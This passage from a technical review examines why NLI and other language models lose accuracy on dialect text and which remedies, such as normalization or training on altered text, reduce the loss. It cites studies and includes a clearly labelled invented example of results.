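| Informal standard | The kids are just about to head off to school. | They've already gone. |
| Misspelt standard | The chldren are abuot to leve for scohol. | They haev alredy left. |
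| Dialect | The children are fixing to leave for school. | They done already left. |

The dialect and misspelt versions are each nine character edits away from the standard one, six in the premise and three in the hypothesis. But the misspellings change six words and the dialect changes only two, so the misspelt item may look stranger than the dialect one. Testing a second misspelt version, matched to the dialect version for perplexity or number of changed words, would show whether this affects accuracy.

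The work would go as follows:

1. Researchers choose about 800 premises with three hypotheses each. These 2,400 items are enough to detect a gap of about two points if a tenth of the answers change.
2. Several dialect speakers write the paraphrase, the informal version and the dialect version. Each speaker writes all three versions of an item, so that personal habits affect the controls as well as the dialect.
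3. A program adds the misspellings.
4. Other dialect speakers label every version without seeing the original label. Nobody labels the same item twice, since they might remember their first answer.
5. The researchers run each model on all five versions with the same prompts.

Each version has 3,200 sentences, so at one minute per sentence the three written versions would take about 160 hours. With three labels per item and 20 seconds per label, the labelling would take another 200 hours and at least fifteen people. Relabelling only a random sample would save time.

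Every version contains the same items and none were translated, so neither harder source sentences nor translation can cause the gap. The researchers would also record the length and word overlap of each pair. If these changed more in the dialect version than in the paraphrases, the researchers could compare items in which the changes were similar. Each pair in the table uses a single variety for both sentences. Pairing dialect premises with standard hypotheses, and standard premises with dialect hypotheses, would show the effect of mixing varieties without requiring new sentences.

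### Dividing up the gap

The following results are invented to illustrate the experiment. In them, the fresh labels differ from the original ones only in the dialect version.

| Version | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 85.0 |
| Standard paraphrase | 83.5 |
| Informal standard | 82.5 |
| Misspelt standard | 83.0 |
| Dialect, scored with the original labels | 77.0 |
| Dialect, scored with the fresh labels | 78.0 |

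A study without controls would report a dialect gap of 8.0 points. With them, the gap divides like this:

| Cause | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | 78.0 − 77.0 | 1.0 |
| Any rewording | 85.0 − 83.5 | 1.5 |
| Informal register | 83.5 − 82.5 | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85.0 − 83.0 | 2.0 |
| Dialect itself | What remains | 2.5 |
| **Total** | 85.0 − 77.0 | **8.0** |

The informal version is compared with the paraphrase, not with the original, because writing informally also involves rewording.

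Whether to subtract the two points for random errors depends on the question. Unfamiliar spellings and endings are part of a dialect, and a speaker who uses them gets less accurate results whatever the cause, so the total effect of the dialect's own forms is 4.5 points. Subtracting the two points leaves 2.5, which is the harm beyond what equally heavy misspelling would do. Dialect speakers who write informally would experience the full 7.0-point loss that remains after the labels are corrected.

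The remainder is also less certain than a simple gap between two scores because it combines four. For each item, it is the informal score plus the misspelt score, minus both the standard and dialect scores. If a tenth of the answers differ in each of the two comparisons involved, and the comparisons' errors are independent, the 95% interval for 2,400 items runs from about 0.7 to 4.3 points. Researchers can calculate this interval more accurately by resampling the premises.

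The division also assumes that the separate losses can be added together, which the results for Singapore English give reason to doubt. A sixth version, in informal standard English with the same number of misspellings, would test this. If the assumption holds, the model should score 80.5% on it. If the model scored only 79.5%, informality and misspelling together would lower accuracy by one point more than the sum of their separate effects, and the loss due to dialect alone would fall from 2.5 points to 1.5.

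## Which does more damage, unfamiliar spelling, endings or words, and why?

Per altered word, an unknown content word probably does the most damage and a changed ending the least. Over a whole text, phonetic spelling can do as much damage as new vocabulary because it alters many words. The most systematic NLI evidence comes from artificial dialects and a single model from 2022, and most of the studies that help explain the errors use tasks other than NLI.

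### Building artificial dialects

Bafna and colleagues wrote a program that turns standard text into an artificial dialect. It makes four kinds of change, each at a rate the researchers choose.

| What changes | What the program does | Spanish example |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds and spelling | Replaces a letter with one for a similar sound, wherever the letter has the same neighbours | *persona que* ("person who") → *persona cue* |
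| Endings | Respells some of the most common word endings | *construida en honor* ("built in honour") → *construica en honir* |
| Function words | Heavily respells words such as articles and auxiliary verbs | *las cabras fueron* ("the goats were") → *luc cabras fiaom* |
| Content words | Replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones | *partículas pequeñas* ("tiny particles") → *piamplesc obleyón* |

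Each change applies throughout the text, as a sound change does in a real language. In the first example, the program changed *q* to *c* wherever it started a word and came before *u*. Every *que* becomes *cue*, but the *q* in *cualquier* ("any") stays because it follows an *l*. Consonants change only into similar consonants, such as *f* into *v*, while vowels change more freely.

The program builds the invented content words from letter sequences common in the language, so they look plausible. The length of each invented word varies randomly around the length of the original.

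The program can also combine changes. With half of the function words and 30% of the content words selected, it changed "Foster care is supposed to provide all the necessities" to "Foster cyal es constaines du provide ayl the necessities". A reader can guess that *du* is "to" and *ayl* is "all", but *constaines* gives no hint of "supposed".

With artificial dialects, unlike real ones, researchers can change one thing at a time and know that the model has never seen the result in its training data. But the program never changes word order or swaps one existing word for another, the way a Cuban does when writing *guagua* for *autobús*. It also alters names, which dialect speakers would normally leave alone.

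### What happened on XNLI

Bafna and colleagues tested bloomz-7b1, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters, on 300 XNLI items per language, with English instructions and no solved examples in the prompts. Before the program changed the standard text, accuracy ranged from 46.0% in Arabic to 60.3% in English, only 13 to 27 points above chance. In Arabic, one more wrong answer would remove 2.6% of the model's above-chance accuracy.

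Averaged over the languages, the share of above-chance accuracy lost was roughly proportional to the share of words altered. At the same rate of alteration, invented content words reduced accuracy more than respelled function words did, as one would expect, since nouns and verbs carry most of the meaning.

Endings mattered less. When the program altered every ending on its list, the average loss was 50% to 70%, depending on the task. A 60% loss would lower the model's English accuracy from 60.3% to about 44%. That is severe, but real dialects change far fewer endings. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the model gets much of the information it needs from word stems. This fits the English NLI results, where changed verb endings caused few errors in VALUE and BERT needed little information from endings in tests by Tan and colleagues.

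The straight line shows averages, and individual artificial dialects can lie far from it. Bafna and colleagues generated ten dialects with the same settings and measured how much the loss varied between them. The table gives the standard deviation as a share of above-chance accuracy, with the equivalent in accuracy points in brackets.

| Setting | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of function words and 30% of content words | 18.1% (3.2) | 9.3% (1.2) |
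| 50% of endings | 9.7% (1.7) | 10.9% (1.4) |
| 10% of letters in context | 17.0% (3.0) | 6.5% (0.8) |

On translation into English, the same settings gave standard deviations of only 2.0% to 6.9%. Bafna and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A translation needs every word, so its quality falls steadily as more words change. An NLI answer may depend on one or two words, so the result varies with whether the program happened to change them.

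The small test set may also be part of the reason. If a dialect changes 10% of the answers on 300 items, and the changes go in either direction at random, accuracy will vary by about 1.8 points (√(0.1/300)) even if all ten dialects are equally hard, which is roughly the spread in the table. Either way, the loss measured on one artificial dialect is a poor guide to the loss on another made with the same settings.

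Bafna and colleagues found accuracy highly sensitive to changes in the words for the three labels, though they give no figure. Bloomz-7b1 chose its answer by comparing the probabilities of these words, which were in the language of the test, and the program could alter them along with the rest of the text. The choice of standard word also mattered. When they used "No" as the Spanish label for contradiction, the model always gave it the highest probability and scored 33%.

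Altering a label changes which answer counts as correct without changing the text that the model has to understand. A dialect test should therefore keep the labels fixed, as XNLIvar does with its English labels.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

Bafna and colleagues warn against ranking the four kinds of change by how steeply the loss rises with the rate, because the same rate can mean different things for different kinds. A 10% rate for content words replaces one distinct word in ten, while a 10% rate for sounds changes one letter in ten in a given context, and most words have several letters. If the letters of a five-letter word change independently, a 10% rate alters up to 41% of such words (1 − 0.9⁵). The steep line for sounds and spelling therefore partly reflects the number of words affected. Only the rates for function words and content words are in the same unit.

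A fairer comparison uses the amount of change found in real dialects. Bafna and colleagues estimated this by comparing word lists for dialects and related languages with those of their larger neighbours. These varieties had no NLI data, so the last column gives the share of its translation score that bloomz-7b1 lost.

| Variety and its neighbour | Content words | Function words | Endings | Letters in context | Translation loss |
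|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awadhi (Hindi) | 15% | 67% | 26% | 5% | 34% |
| Malay (Indonesian) | 19% | 46% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Egyptian Arabic (standard Arabic) | 19% | 50% | 10% | 4% | 40% |
| Moroccan Arabic (standard Arabic) | 32% | 60% | 12% | 3% | 9% |
| Iraqi Arabic (standard Arabic) | 9% | 32% | 8% | 3% | 56% |
| Danish (German) | 50% | 98% | 71% | 10% | 60% |

Closely related languages and dialects share most of their content words but often differ in half or more of their function words. Changed function words can therefore cause much of the damage, even though each one does little harm. In a sample of 70 Awadhi sentences, changed content words broke the translation but were rare. The model's translation failed completely 19 times, and the researchers attributed 16 of those failures to changed endings and function words and only three to a changed content word.

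These rates poorly predict the loss for a single dialect, as the Arabic rows show. Iraqi Arabic is at least as close to the standard as Moroccan on all four measures, yet its loss was six times as large. One possible reason is that the model had seen some dialects in training and not others. Bafna and colleagues suspect that it had seen Galician, which it translated better than Spanish.

Real dialect words also do less harm than invented ones because a model may have seen them in another language. The Occitan *cambiar* ("to change") is foreign to French but may be familiar from Spanish, whereas *piamplesc* is made up. The artificial dialects therefore probably overstate the harm from dialect words.

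Bafna and colleagues also combined changes in Hindi. On XNLI, altering both endings and words did about as much harm as altering words alone, partly because the program replaces a whole content word, including its ending, with an invented one. If it alters half the endings and then replaces 30% of the content words, only 35% of the words still have an altered ending (0.5 × 0.7). On a story-completion task, the combined loss was closer to the sum of the separate losses.

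### Reworded and respelled Spanish

The Spanish part of XNLIvar seems to offer a direct comparison between words and spelling in real dialects. According to Bengoetxea and colleagues, the speakers from Ecuador and Uruguay mostly changed words and grammar, as in *nuevos edificios* ("new buildings") for *construcción futura* ("future construction"), and kept the standard spelling. The speakers from Cuba, Andalusia and Tenerife mostly respelled words to match their pronunciation, as in *mihma* for *misma* ("same") and *fuersa* for *fuerza* ("strength"). These are the accuracies of XLM-RoBERTa:

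| Variety | Main change | Items (inferred) | Model transfer | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Words and grammar | 150 | 78.67 | 84.67 | 76.67 |
| Uruguay | Words and grammar | 39 | 82.05 | 82.05 | 76.92 |
| Cuba | Spelling | 195 | 79.49 | 79.49 | 72.82 |
| Andalusia | Spelling | 165 | 69.70 | 70.91 | 72.12 |
| Tenerife | Spelling | 117 | 58.97 | 61.54 | 64.10 |

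Bengoetxea and colleagues conclude that non-standard spelling lowers accuracy. The edit distances support this, because the Ecuadorian and Uruguayan versions, which were reworded rather than respelled, had the most character edits and the highest accuracy. With mDeBERTa, the other multilingual encoder, both scored higher than all three respelled varieties under every method.

But the Cuban results do not fit well with respelling as the main cause. With model transfer, XLM-RoBERTa got 79.5% of the Cuban items right, compared with 79.4% of the Ecuadorian and Uruguayan items combined. The whole difference between reworded and respelled Spanish in these results comes from Andalusia and Tenerife. If respelling were the main cause, accuracy should have been lower on the Cuban items too, unless Cuban speakers respelled fewer words.

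The Uruguayan result also rests on very little text. Bengoetxea and colleagues do not report how many items each variety has, but the counts in the table fit all the published percentages and add up to the total of 666. By those counts, Uruguay's 39 items would come from only 13 premises with three hypotheses each. Even if the items were independent, the 95% interval around Uruguay's 82% would run from about 67% to 91%.

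Tenerife's source sentences may also have been harder to begin with. The translate-test column gives a rough check, because the encoder is given an English translation without the Spanish spelling. Tenerife still scored 12.6 points below Ecuador, compared with 19.7 points with model transfer and 23.1 with translate-train. Some of the remaining gap could come from translation errors, since a translation system may also mistranslate *mihma*. The smaller gap is what one would expect if both spelling and harder sentences played a part.

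Even a clean result would not show that unfamiliar words are harmless, because the Ecuadorian and Uruguayan speakers mostly replaced familiar words with other familiar words. *Nuevos edificios*, for example, is ordinary Spanish that appears many times in the training data of all these models. The program of Bafna and colleagues instead used words that do not exist. The damage depends on whether a word is common in the training data, and a regional word can be either common or very rare.

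### How a respelled word breaks up

There is good reason to expect respelling to cause trouble, since it turns frequent words into rare strings that the tokenizer splits into pieces. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang give the example of "coffee", which is one token, and "cofee", which becomes "co", "fe" and "e". The two spellings differ by one letter but have no token in common. The model has learned what the "coffee" token means from thousands of sentences, while the three pieces occur in so many unrelated words that none of them suggests a drink.

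A model also receives each token as a number, so its input doesn't directly show that "coffee" contains the letters of "co" and "fe". The model has to learn the connection from texts in which both spellings occur in similar sentences.

Whether the damage affects the NLI label depends on the rest of the item. Given the constructed premise "The nurse spilled cofee on the chart", a model has to know what was spilled to see that it entails "The nurse spilled a drink", but not to see that it contradicts "The chart stayed clean". Context can also reveal what an unfamiliar word means. In a translation test by Bafna and colleagues, bloomz-7b1 correctly translated *piamplesc obleyón* as "tiny particles" in a sentence about everything in the universe consisting of *piamplesc obleyón* called atoms.

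A changed ending usually leaves more of the word intact than a changed spelling does. If a dialect drops the plural *-s*, "boots" becomes "boot", which is a common token with nearly the same meaning. A new word may be a single familiar token, or it may break into misleading pieces, as when "buskin", an old word for a kind of boot, becomes "bus" and "kin".

### Can more training data repair the damage?

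Srivastava and Chiang tested how well BERT, an encoder from 2018, adapts to nine kinds of change in text. They altered Wikipedia sentences and trained the model further on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 of them. Then they hid one word affected by the change in each of 931 new sentences for it to predict. The table gives the percentage of hidden tokens that BERT predicted correctly. On unaltered text, before any further training, it got 58.8%.

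| Change | Example | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Move every letter one place in the alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Split words at random, same spelling | boots → boot, s | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Split words into letters, same spelling | boots → b, o, o, t, s | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
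| Pig Latin | boots → ootsbay | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Drop grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Use a more specific word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Use the opposite word | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

With ten times as many training sentences, accuracy on swapped consonants rose only from 15.3% to 18.8%, while accuracy on more specific words tripled. When a known word appears in new places, BERT only has to learn a new use for tokens it already has, but after respelling it has to learn a separate sequence of tokens for each word. Dropped endings were the easiest to learn, with only 264 sentences needed for most of the gain.

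The very low starting scores don't measure understanding, because BERT had to produce the altered form. If it filled the gap with "boots" where the altered text had "boot", the answer counted as wrong, although BERT may have understood the sentence perfectly. An NLI model only has to read the altered form, which is easier. The test with opposite words is also more extreme than any dialect.

The scores are not fully comparable between rows either, because they count tokens, so a word split into five letters gives five chances to be right. When Srivastava and Chiang required every token of the word to be correct, BERT's score on swapped consonants after 2,641 sentences fell from 15.3% to 2.4%. Each result also comes from a single training run. The contrast between words and spelling is too large for these problems to explain, at least for predicting words. Nobody has shown that NLI accuracy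 would follow the same curves.

Multilingual BERT, trained on about a hundred languages, performed better than the English model on changes in meaning. After the most training, it reached 41.7% on exchanged prefixes and suffixes, compared with the English model's 35.7%, but only 13.2% on swapped consonants. Srivastava and Chiang suggest that a multilingual model ties words less rigidly to particular meanings.

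### Do models learn spelling patterns or single words?

Dialect spelling is often regular. Someone who has worked out that *ehta* is *esta* can apply the same rule to *dehpedía*. If models did this too, they would need to see only part of a dialect's vocabulary to read the rest.

British and American spelling give a simple test, because the differences follow a few rules and the meaning stays the same. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, tested the language model T5 on sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, ..., and tree" and compared the probabilities it gave to British and American spellings in the gap. T5 gave the British spelling an average probability of 61% after a British word and 14% after an American one, a difference of 47 points.

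Nielsen and colleagues then put invented words in the gap, such as *larbour* and *larbor*. The British version got 44% after a British word and 32% after an American one, a shift of only 12 points. T5 had mostly learned which known words go together, and only weakly that *-our* goes with *-ise*. The test used only ten invented pairs and a model from 2019, so it is weak evidence about current models. It also measures which spelling a model predicts, and a model can correctly interpret a spelling it would not have predicted.

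Bavarian is a harder case because it has no standard spelling. For *Make Every Letter Count* (Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues, 2025), native speakers matched words from the Bavarian Wikipedia with their German equivalents. Each German word had 2.6 Bavarian spellings on average. *Zweisprachig* ("bilingual"), for example, appears as *zwaasprochig* and *zwaspråchig*. The researchers then asked nine language models to translate 10,775 of the Bavarian words into German.

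Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, did best with 58.6%. Some of its errors were on words that are only partly recognisable. It translated *Iabaprifung* ("audit", German *Überprüfung*) as *Jahresprüfung* ("yearly test"), getting only the second half right, and *Vameahrung* ("proliferation", German *Vermehrung*) as *Wanderung* ("hike"). Across the models, accuracy was lower for words that differed from German in more letters, but those words also tend to be longer, and long words may be harder for other reasons.

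In a second task, the models judged whether a Bavarian word was a direct translation of a German one, an inflected form of it, or unrelated. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, the best at this, correctly labelled only 16% of inflected forms. It called 48% of them direct translations and 35% unrelated. Both are errors for someone compiling a dictionary, but for NLI the first is mostly harmless, because the model has still found the right word. Counted this way, the model connected 64% of inflected forms with their German word, compared with 73% of direct translations. An added ending made a word somewhat harder to recognise, although the two groups contain different mixes of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

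These were single words, but an NLI model is given whole sentences. When Litschko and colleagues added an example of the word in use, most models translated slightly better. The word list also contains only Bavarian words that look similar to German ones, so it cannot be used to test whether respelled words are harder than entirely different ones.

### Is the tokenizer the whole explanation?

Unfamiliar text can be harder for a model even when it splits into no more pieces than familiar text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 American words with their British counterparts. Eight of the nine tokenizers they tested split the British spellings into more pieces, but only 3% to 5% more. They then compared pairs of sentences that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the regional word or spelling. The British sentence was still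 less predictable for all ten model versions they tested.

The likely reason is frequency. In C4, a large collection of web pages used for training, 75% of the spellings that differ between American and British English were American. A model can split a British word into only a few pieces and still have seen it less often. Nayeem and Rafiei did not test whether the models understood the British sentences less well, and a small difference in predictability may not change an NLI label.

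Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested the tokenizer's role more directly, using the reasoning problems that speakers of African American English rewrote for Lin and colleagues. Yang fed the problems to nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models one character at a time, so that standard and dialect words were split in the same way. If differences in how the input was split caused the gap between standard and dialect versions, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

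This rules out a simple version of the explanation, in which the only problem is that dialect text is split into too many pieces. The tokenizer could still have affected what the models learned. They were trained on text in ordinary tokens, and whatever they failed to learn about dialect spellings would still be missing when they read single letters. Yang trained no models, so the experiment can't separate the tokenizer's effect on training from a lack of dialect in the data.

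Token count is a poor guide to accuracy loss. Yang found that in sentences rewritten by Multi-VALUE, African American English needed more tokens than standard English, while Indian and Singapore English needed fewer, probably because their rules drop many small words. But missing words also make a sentence harder, and Singapore and Indian English caused larger losses than African American English when Held and colleagues tested NLI on Multi-VALUE text.

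Yang also looked for the penalty at other stages of a model's development:

- **Predicting text.** All nine base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, found the dialect problems harder to predict. A typical dialect token was about 1.75 times as improbable as a standard one.
- **Learning from text.** Yang calculated how each problem would change a model's parameters if the model trained on it. The changes from the standard and dialect versions of one problem had a similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for two unrelated standard problems. But random capital letters gave 0.34, so this measure seems to respond more to the look of a text than to its meaning.
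- **Rewarding answers.** Developers use reward models to score answers during later training. Eight of the ten that Yang tested scored the standard and dialect versions differently, but the differences were small, and which version they favoured depended on the task.

Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The measurements fit that view and show differences at each stage, but they don't show how much each difference contributes to wrong answers.

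The comparison with random errors is the most relevant to spelling. Dialect lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, while swapped, missing, added or randomly capitalised letters, and translation into other languages, lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Some of this noise made the text at least as unfamiliar to the models as dialect did, so unfamiliar strings of letters cannot account for the whole loss on these problems. The rest could come from grammar, word choice or changes in meaning. Yang used a model that compares whole sentences to check that standard and dialect texts had similar meanings, but on tweets and CoQA questions, not on the reasoning problems. Such a comparison can also miss a single changed word, which can be enough to change an NLI label.

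## What reduces the drop?

Researchers have tried changing the text before the model reads it, changing the training text, and using a more capable model. Training on text with random spelling changes has the best evidence of raising accuracy on real dialects, but that evidence comes only from tasks other than NLI. On dialect NLI, adding non-standard Basque to the training text lowered accuracy. The dialect NLI studies did not try converting the test items to standard language first.

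### How to judge a remedy

A remedy should shrink the gap by raising accuracy on dialect. The gap also shrinks when accuracy on standard text falls, and a model that answers "neutral" to everything has no gap at all. When Painter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on varied English, its gap narrowed mostly because it did worse on standard English. The best way to compare remedies is by dialect accuracy first, and then by whether standard accuracy has held up.

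The dialect in the test should also be absent from the data used to build the remedy. Dacon, Liu and Tang (2022), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Inherent Linguistic Bias of African American English through Inference*, wrote a program that turns "They are smiling at their parents" into "Dey smilin at they parents". BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.8% on the original MultiNLI items to 79.8% on the rewritten ones. Their simplest remedy adds the program's output to the training data, so that the model is trained on every pair in both varieties. But the training data then contains the program's substitutions, such as "da" for "the", many thousands of times. If the model does well on test items from the same program, it may have learned little beyond those substitutions. Reviewers also noticed that the program drops *is* and *are* more regularly than speakers do.

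Testing on a different genre can be enough to show that a remedy fits its training data too closely. Tan and colleagues trained BERT-base for one extra round on sentences with word endings altered to cause errors. They compared this with their own method, which splits each word into a base form and a grammatical marker and needs no altered sentences. The table gives accuracy on standard and altered MultiNLI text.

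| Method | Genres in the training data | Other genres |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 83.44 → 58.70 | 83.59 → 59.75 |
| Extra training on altered sentences | 83.86 → 83.87 | 83.86 → 75.77 |
| Splitting words, with an extra round of ordinary training | 82.21 → 81.05 | 83.36 → 81.04 |

Training on altered sentences closed the gap for familiar genres but left an eight-point gap for unfamiliar ones. Splitting words left a gap of one to two points for both.

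Developers who serve speakers of one known dialect have good reason to train on that dialect. They should then test on different sentences by different writers, though a good result would not show that the remedy helps with other dialects. The Basque test set that Bengoetxea and colleagues published in 2026 would allow a stricter test because it has the same items in three dialects. Researchers could develop a remedy on some items in Western and Central Basque, then test it on the remaining items in Navarrese-Lapurdian.

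### Normalizing or translating the input

Normalization converts dialect text to the standard variety and leaves the model unchanged. It also removes the mismatch when the premise and hypothesis are in different varieties.

Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026), in *ViDia2Std*, trained normalizers on dialect sentences from Vietnamese Facebook comments, paired with standard Vietnamese versions written by native speakers. They then ran an existing sentiment classifier on 1,603 test sentences. Its accuracy was 50.6% on the dialect sentences and 62.1% after normalization, which corrected 265 answers and made 80 correct ones wrong. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, χ² = 99). However, the labels treated as correct came from two language models, so some may be wrong. The paper also does not report the classifier's accuracy on the native speakers' standard versions, which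 would show how much of the loss the normalizer recovered.

In one of their translation examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated *Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô*, which means "My wife doesn't know you", as "I don't know where you are", but it translated the standard version correctly. Across six translation systems, normalization improved 583 translations and made 252 worse. Ta and colleagues attribute 44 of the 252 to the normalizer changing the meaning and another 90 to inconsistent scoring by the language model that judged the translations. Inconsistent scoring must have produced some of the improvements too.

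In NLI, a normalizer that changes the meaning can change the correct label. Here is a constructed example in African American English, where *be* can mark a habit:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | My sister be singing in the kitchen. | My sister is in the kitchen right now. | Neutral |
| Normalized | My sister is singing in the kitchen. | My sister is in the kitchen right now. | Entailment |

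Even a model that interprets the normalized premise correctly will get this item wrong. The normalization error is also hard to spot because the normalized sentence is fluent standard English. A normalizer for NLI therefore needs one check that its output is in the standard variety and another that it keeps the meaning. People judged these separately in *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025), which deals with Greek proverbs.

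The accuracy of normalizers varies a great deal between languages. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got 97.6% of words right in English, 88.1% in Dutch and 78.1% in Korean. A specialised normalizer reached 91.8% in Korean. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would get every word right in about 61% of 20-word English items (0.976²⁰) but only about 8% of Dutch ones. Many errors would not affect the label, but an error in a negation or an important noun could.

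Normalizing dialect text badly can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) scores normalized Bangla by its overlap with a correct standard version. The unchanged dialect text scored 39.66, higher than the outputs of both Mistral 7B with solved examples and Llama 3.1 8B without them. Llama's main problem was using the wrong script, which it did in 69.5% of its outputs.

Normalizing the premise and hypothesis separately adds another risk, because the normalizer may choose different standard words for the same dialect word. Artetxe and colleagues found much the same problem with translating the two sentences separately. Normalizing both sentences together could keep the wording consistent.

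There is little evidence on what reduces the drop in NLI. Aluguvelly's program recovered most of the accuracy lost to emoji, but it used the same word list that was used to create the emoji text. Tran and colleagues note that they did not test normalization on their Vietnamese items, so they cannot tell how much of the loss it would recover.

Translating the items into English only shifts the problem to the translation system, which then has to handle the dialect. In the 2025 tests by Bengoetxea and colleagues, XLM-RoBERTa lost more accuracy on dialect Basque with this method than with either of the other two methods.

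### Adding non-standard text to the training data

A model might handle dialect better if it were trained on more of it. Azurmendi and colleagues built the BERnaT encoders to test this in Basque. Their standard corpus has 1.22 billion words, and their diverse corpus has 188 million words from social media and 21 million from books written between the 16th century and 1975, mostly before Basque had a common standard. An automatic classifier labelled about 14% of the social media sentences and 73% of those in the books as non-standard, compared with less than 1% in Wikipedia and news.

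The largest model trained on both corpora had almost no gap, scoring 72.79% on the standard NLI items and 72.82% on the dialect ones. But it was 1.2 points less accurate on dialect than the model trained only on standard text, a difference of 11 items out of 894. In the two smaller sizes, adding diverse text lowered dialect accuracy by about three points. Azurmendi and colleagues write that diverse text does not degrade results on standard NLI, yet accuracy on the standard items fell by 0.8 to 3.3 points, depending on model size.

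Better tokenization did not help either. Each model had a tokenizer built from its own training text. The standard tokenizer split words in the diverse corpus into 1.62 pieces on average, and the combined one into 1.45. The combined tokenizer therefore probably split dialect into fewer pieces, but the combined models were still less accurate on it.

NLI seems to be an exception. Azurmendi and colleagues also tested five other tasks with non-standard text, including sentiment analysis of tweets and grammatical tagging of historical texts. The large combined model beat the standard one on all five, by an average of one point. They attribute the NLI result to the large number of labelled pairs (392,000), since earlier training matters less when a model has many examples of the task. The other tasks had between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples.

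That could explain why diverse text brought no benefit on NLI, but not why the model trained only on diverse text did ten points worse. A simpler explanation is that its corpus was only about a sixth as large. The combined model also lost accuracy, though less. It had all the standard text, so a shortage of text cannot explain that loss, but chance may account for part of it.

### Training on altered text

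Dialect text is scarce, but a program can alter any amount of standard text. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued the training of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on German, Italian and Arabic web pages with four kinds of change:

- **Character changes:** the program adds, deletes, replaces or swaps letters, with at most one change per word.
- **Random splitting:** the letters stay the same, but the tokenizer cuts some words into different pieces.
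- **Token replacement:** random tokens replace 5% of the originals.
- **Sound-based changes:** letters change to ones for similar sounds, using a program based on how related languages and dialects differ.

The question *Regnet es heute* ("Is it raining today") might become *Regnet es helte* with character changes and *Regnet ec höuta* with sound-based ones. In real South Tyrolean dialect, it is *Regnt s heinte*.

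A comparison of these methods would be unfair if one altered the text more heavily than another. Srivastava and Chiang measured how much the character changes increased the number of tokens per word and shortened the tokens. They then adjusted the rates of random splitting and sound-based changes in each language until these had about the same effect. Token replacement does not move token boundaries, so they could not match its rate this way and chose 5% as roughly comparable.

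They also continued the training on the same kind of text without any changes. Llama 2 had learned mostly from English, so more German of any kind might improve its German. Without this control, that improvement would look like a benefit of the altered spelling.

After this training, Srivastava and Chiang froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations for each task, using labelled examples only in the standard variety. One task was German intent detection, or working out what a user wants a digital assistant to do, such as set an alarm. The table shows intent detection accuracy in three dialects and a simple average over all nine tasks, some of which use F1 scores.

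| Continued training | German intent detection, dialects | Average of nine tasks, dialects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| Clean text | 65.4 | 51.4 |
| Random splitting | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| Token replacement | 64.1 | 51.4 |
| Sound-based changes | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| Character changes | 71.2 | 52.9 |

In German intent detection, training on text with random character changes raised accuracy on dialect by 10.1 points. Training on clean text accounts for 4.3 of these points, and the character changes account for the other 5.8. Accuracy on standard German also rose slightly, from 94.2% to 95.5%, so the gap narrowed because accuracy on dialect improved. The method also meets the second criterion because the random changes don't imitate any dialect, although the web pages used for training may have contained a little dialect by accident.

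The other methods look much less useful when compared with the control, continued training on clean text. Srivastava and Chiang emphasise that continued training beat the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, but nine of the 45 involved training on clean text. Character changes did better than clean text on seven of the nine tasks, sound-based changes and token replacement on four each, and random splitting on two. Only character changes had a clearly higher average than clean text.

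The advantage of character changes over clean text was largest in German, at 2.6 to 5.8 points, and close to zero on average in Arabic. The German dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic ones differ more in words and grammar. Character changes therefore probably help a model recognise respelled words, but they cannot teach it the meaning of dialect words such as *guagua* (bus).

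Srivastava and Chiang repeated part of the experiment once with Qwen2 7B, which had been trained on more languages. On German intent detection, its dialect accuracy was 61.9% with no extra training, 63.5% after training on clean text and 70.3% after training on text with character changes. On recognising names in German dialects, however, training with character changes lowered the score from 63.6 to 62.4.

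The nine tasks cover intents, names, topics, sentiment and the details of a user's request, but not NLI. A single recognisable word is often enough to find an intent or a topic. NLI depends more on how two sentences relate, and small words can decide the label. If a random deletion turns the German *kein* ("no") into *ein* ("a"), the model may learn to treat the two as variants of one word. That would hardly matter for recognising a request to set an alarm, but in NLI it could lead the model to label a contradiction as an entailment. Researchers would need to run the same experiment on NLI to find out whether the benefit outweighs this risk.

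### Is a more capable model enough?

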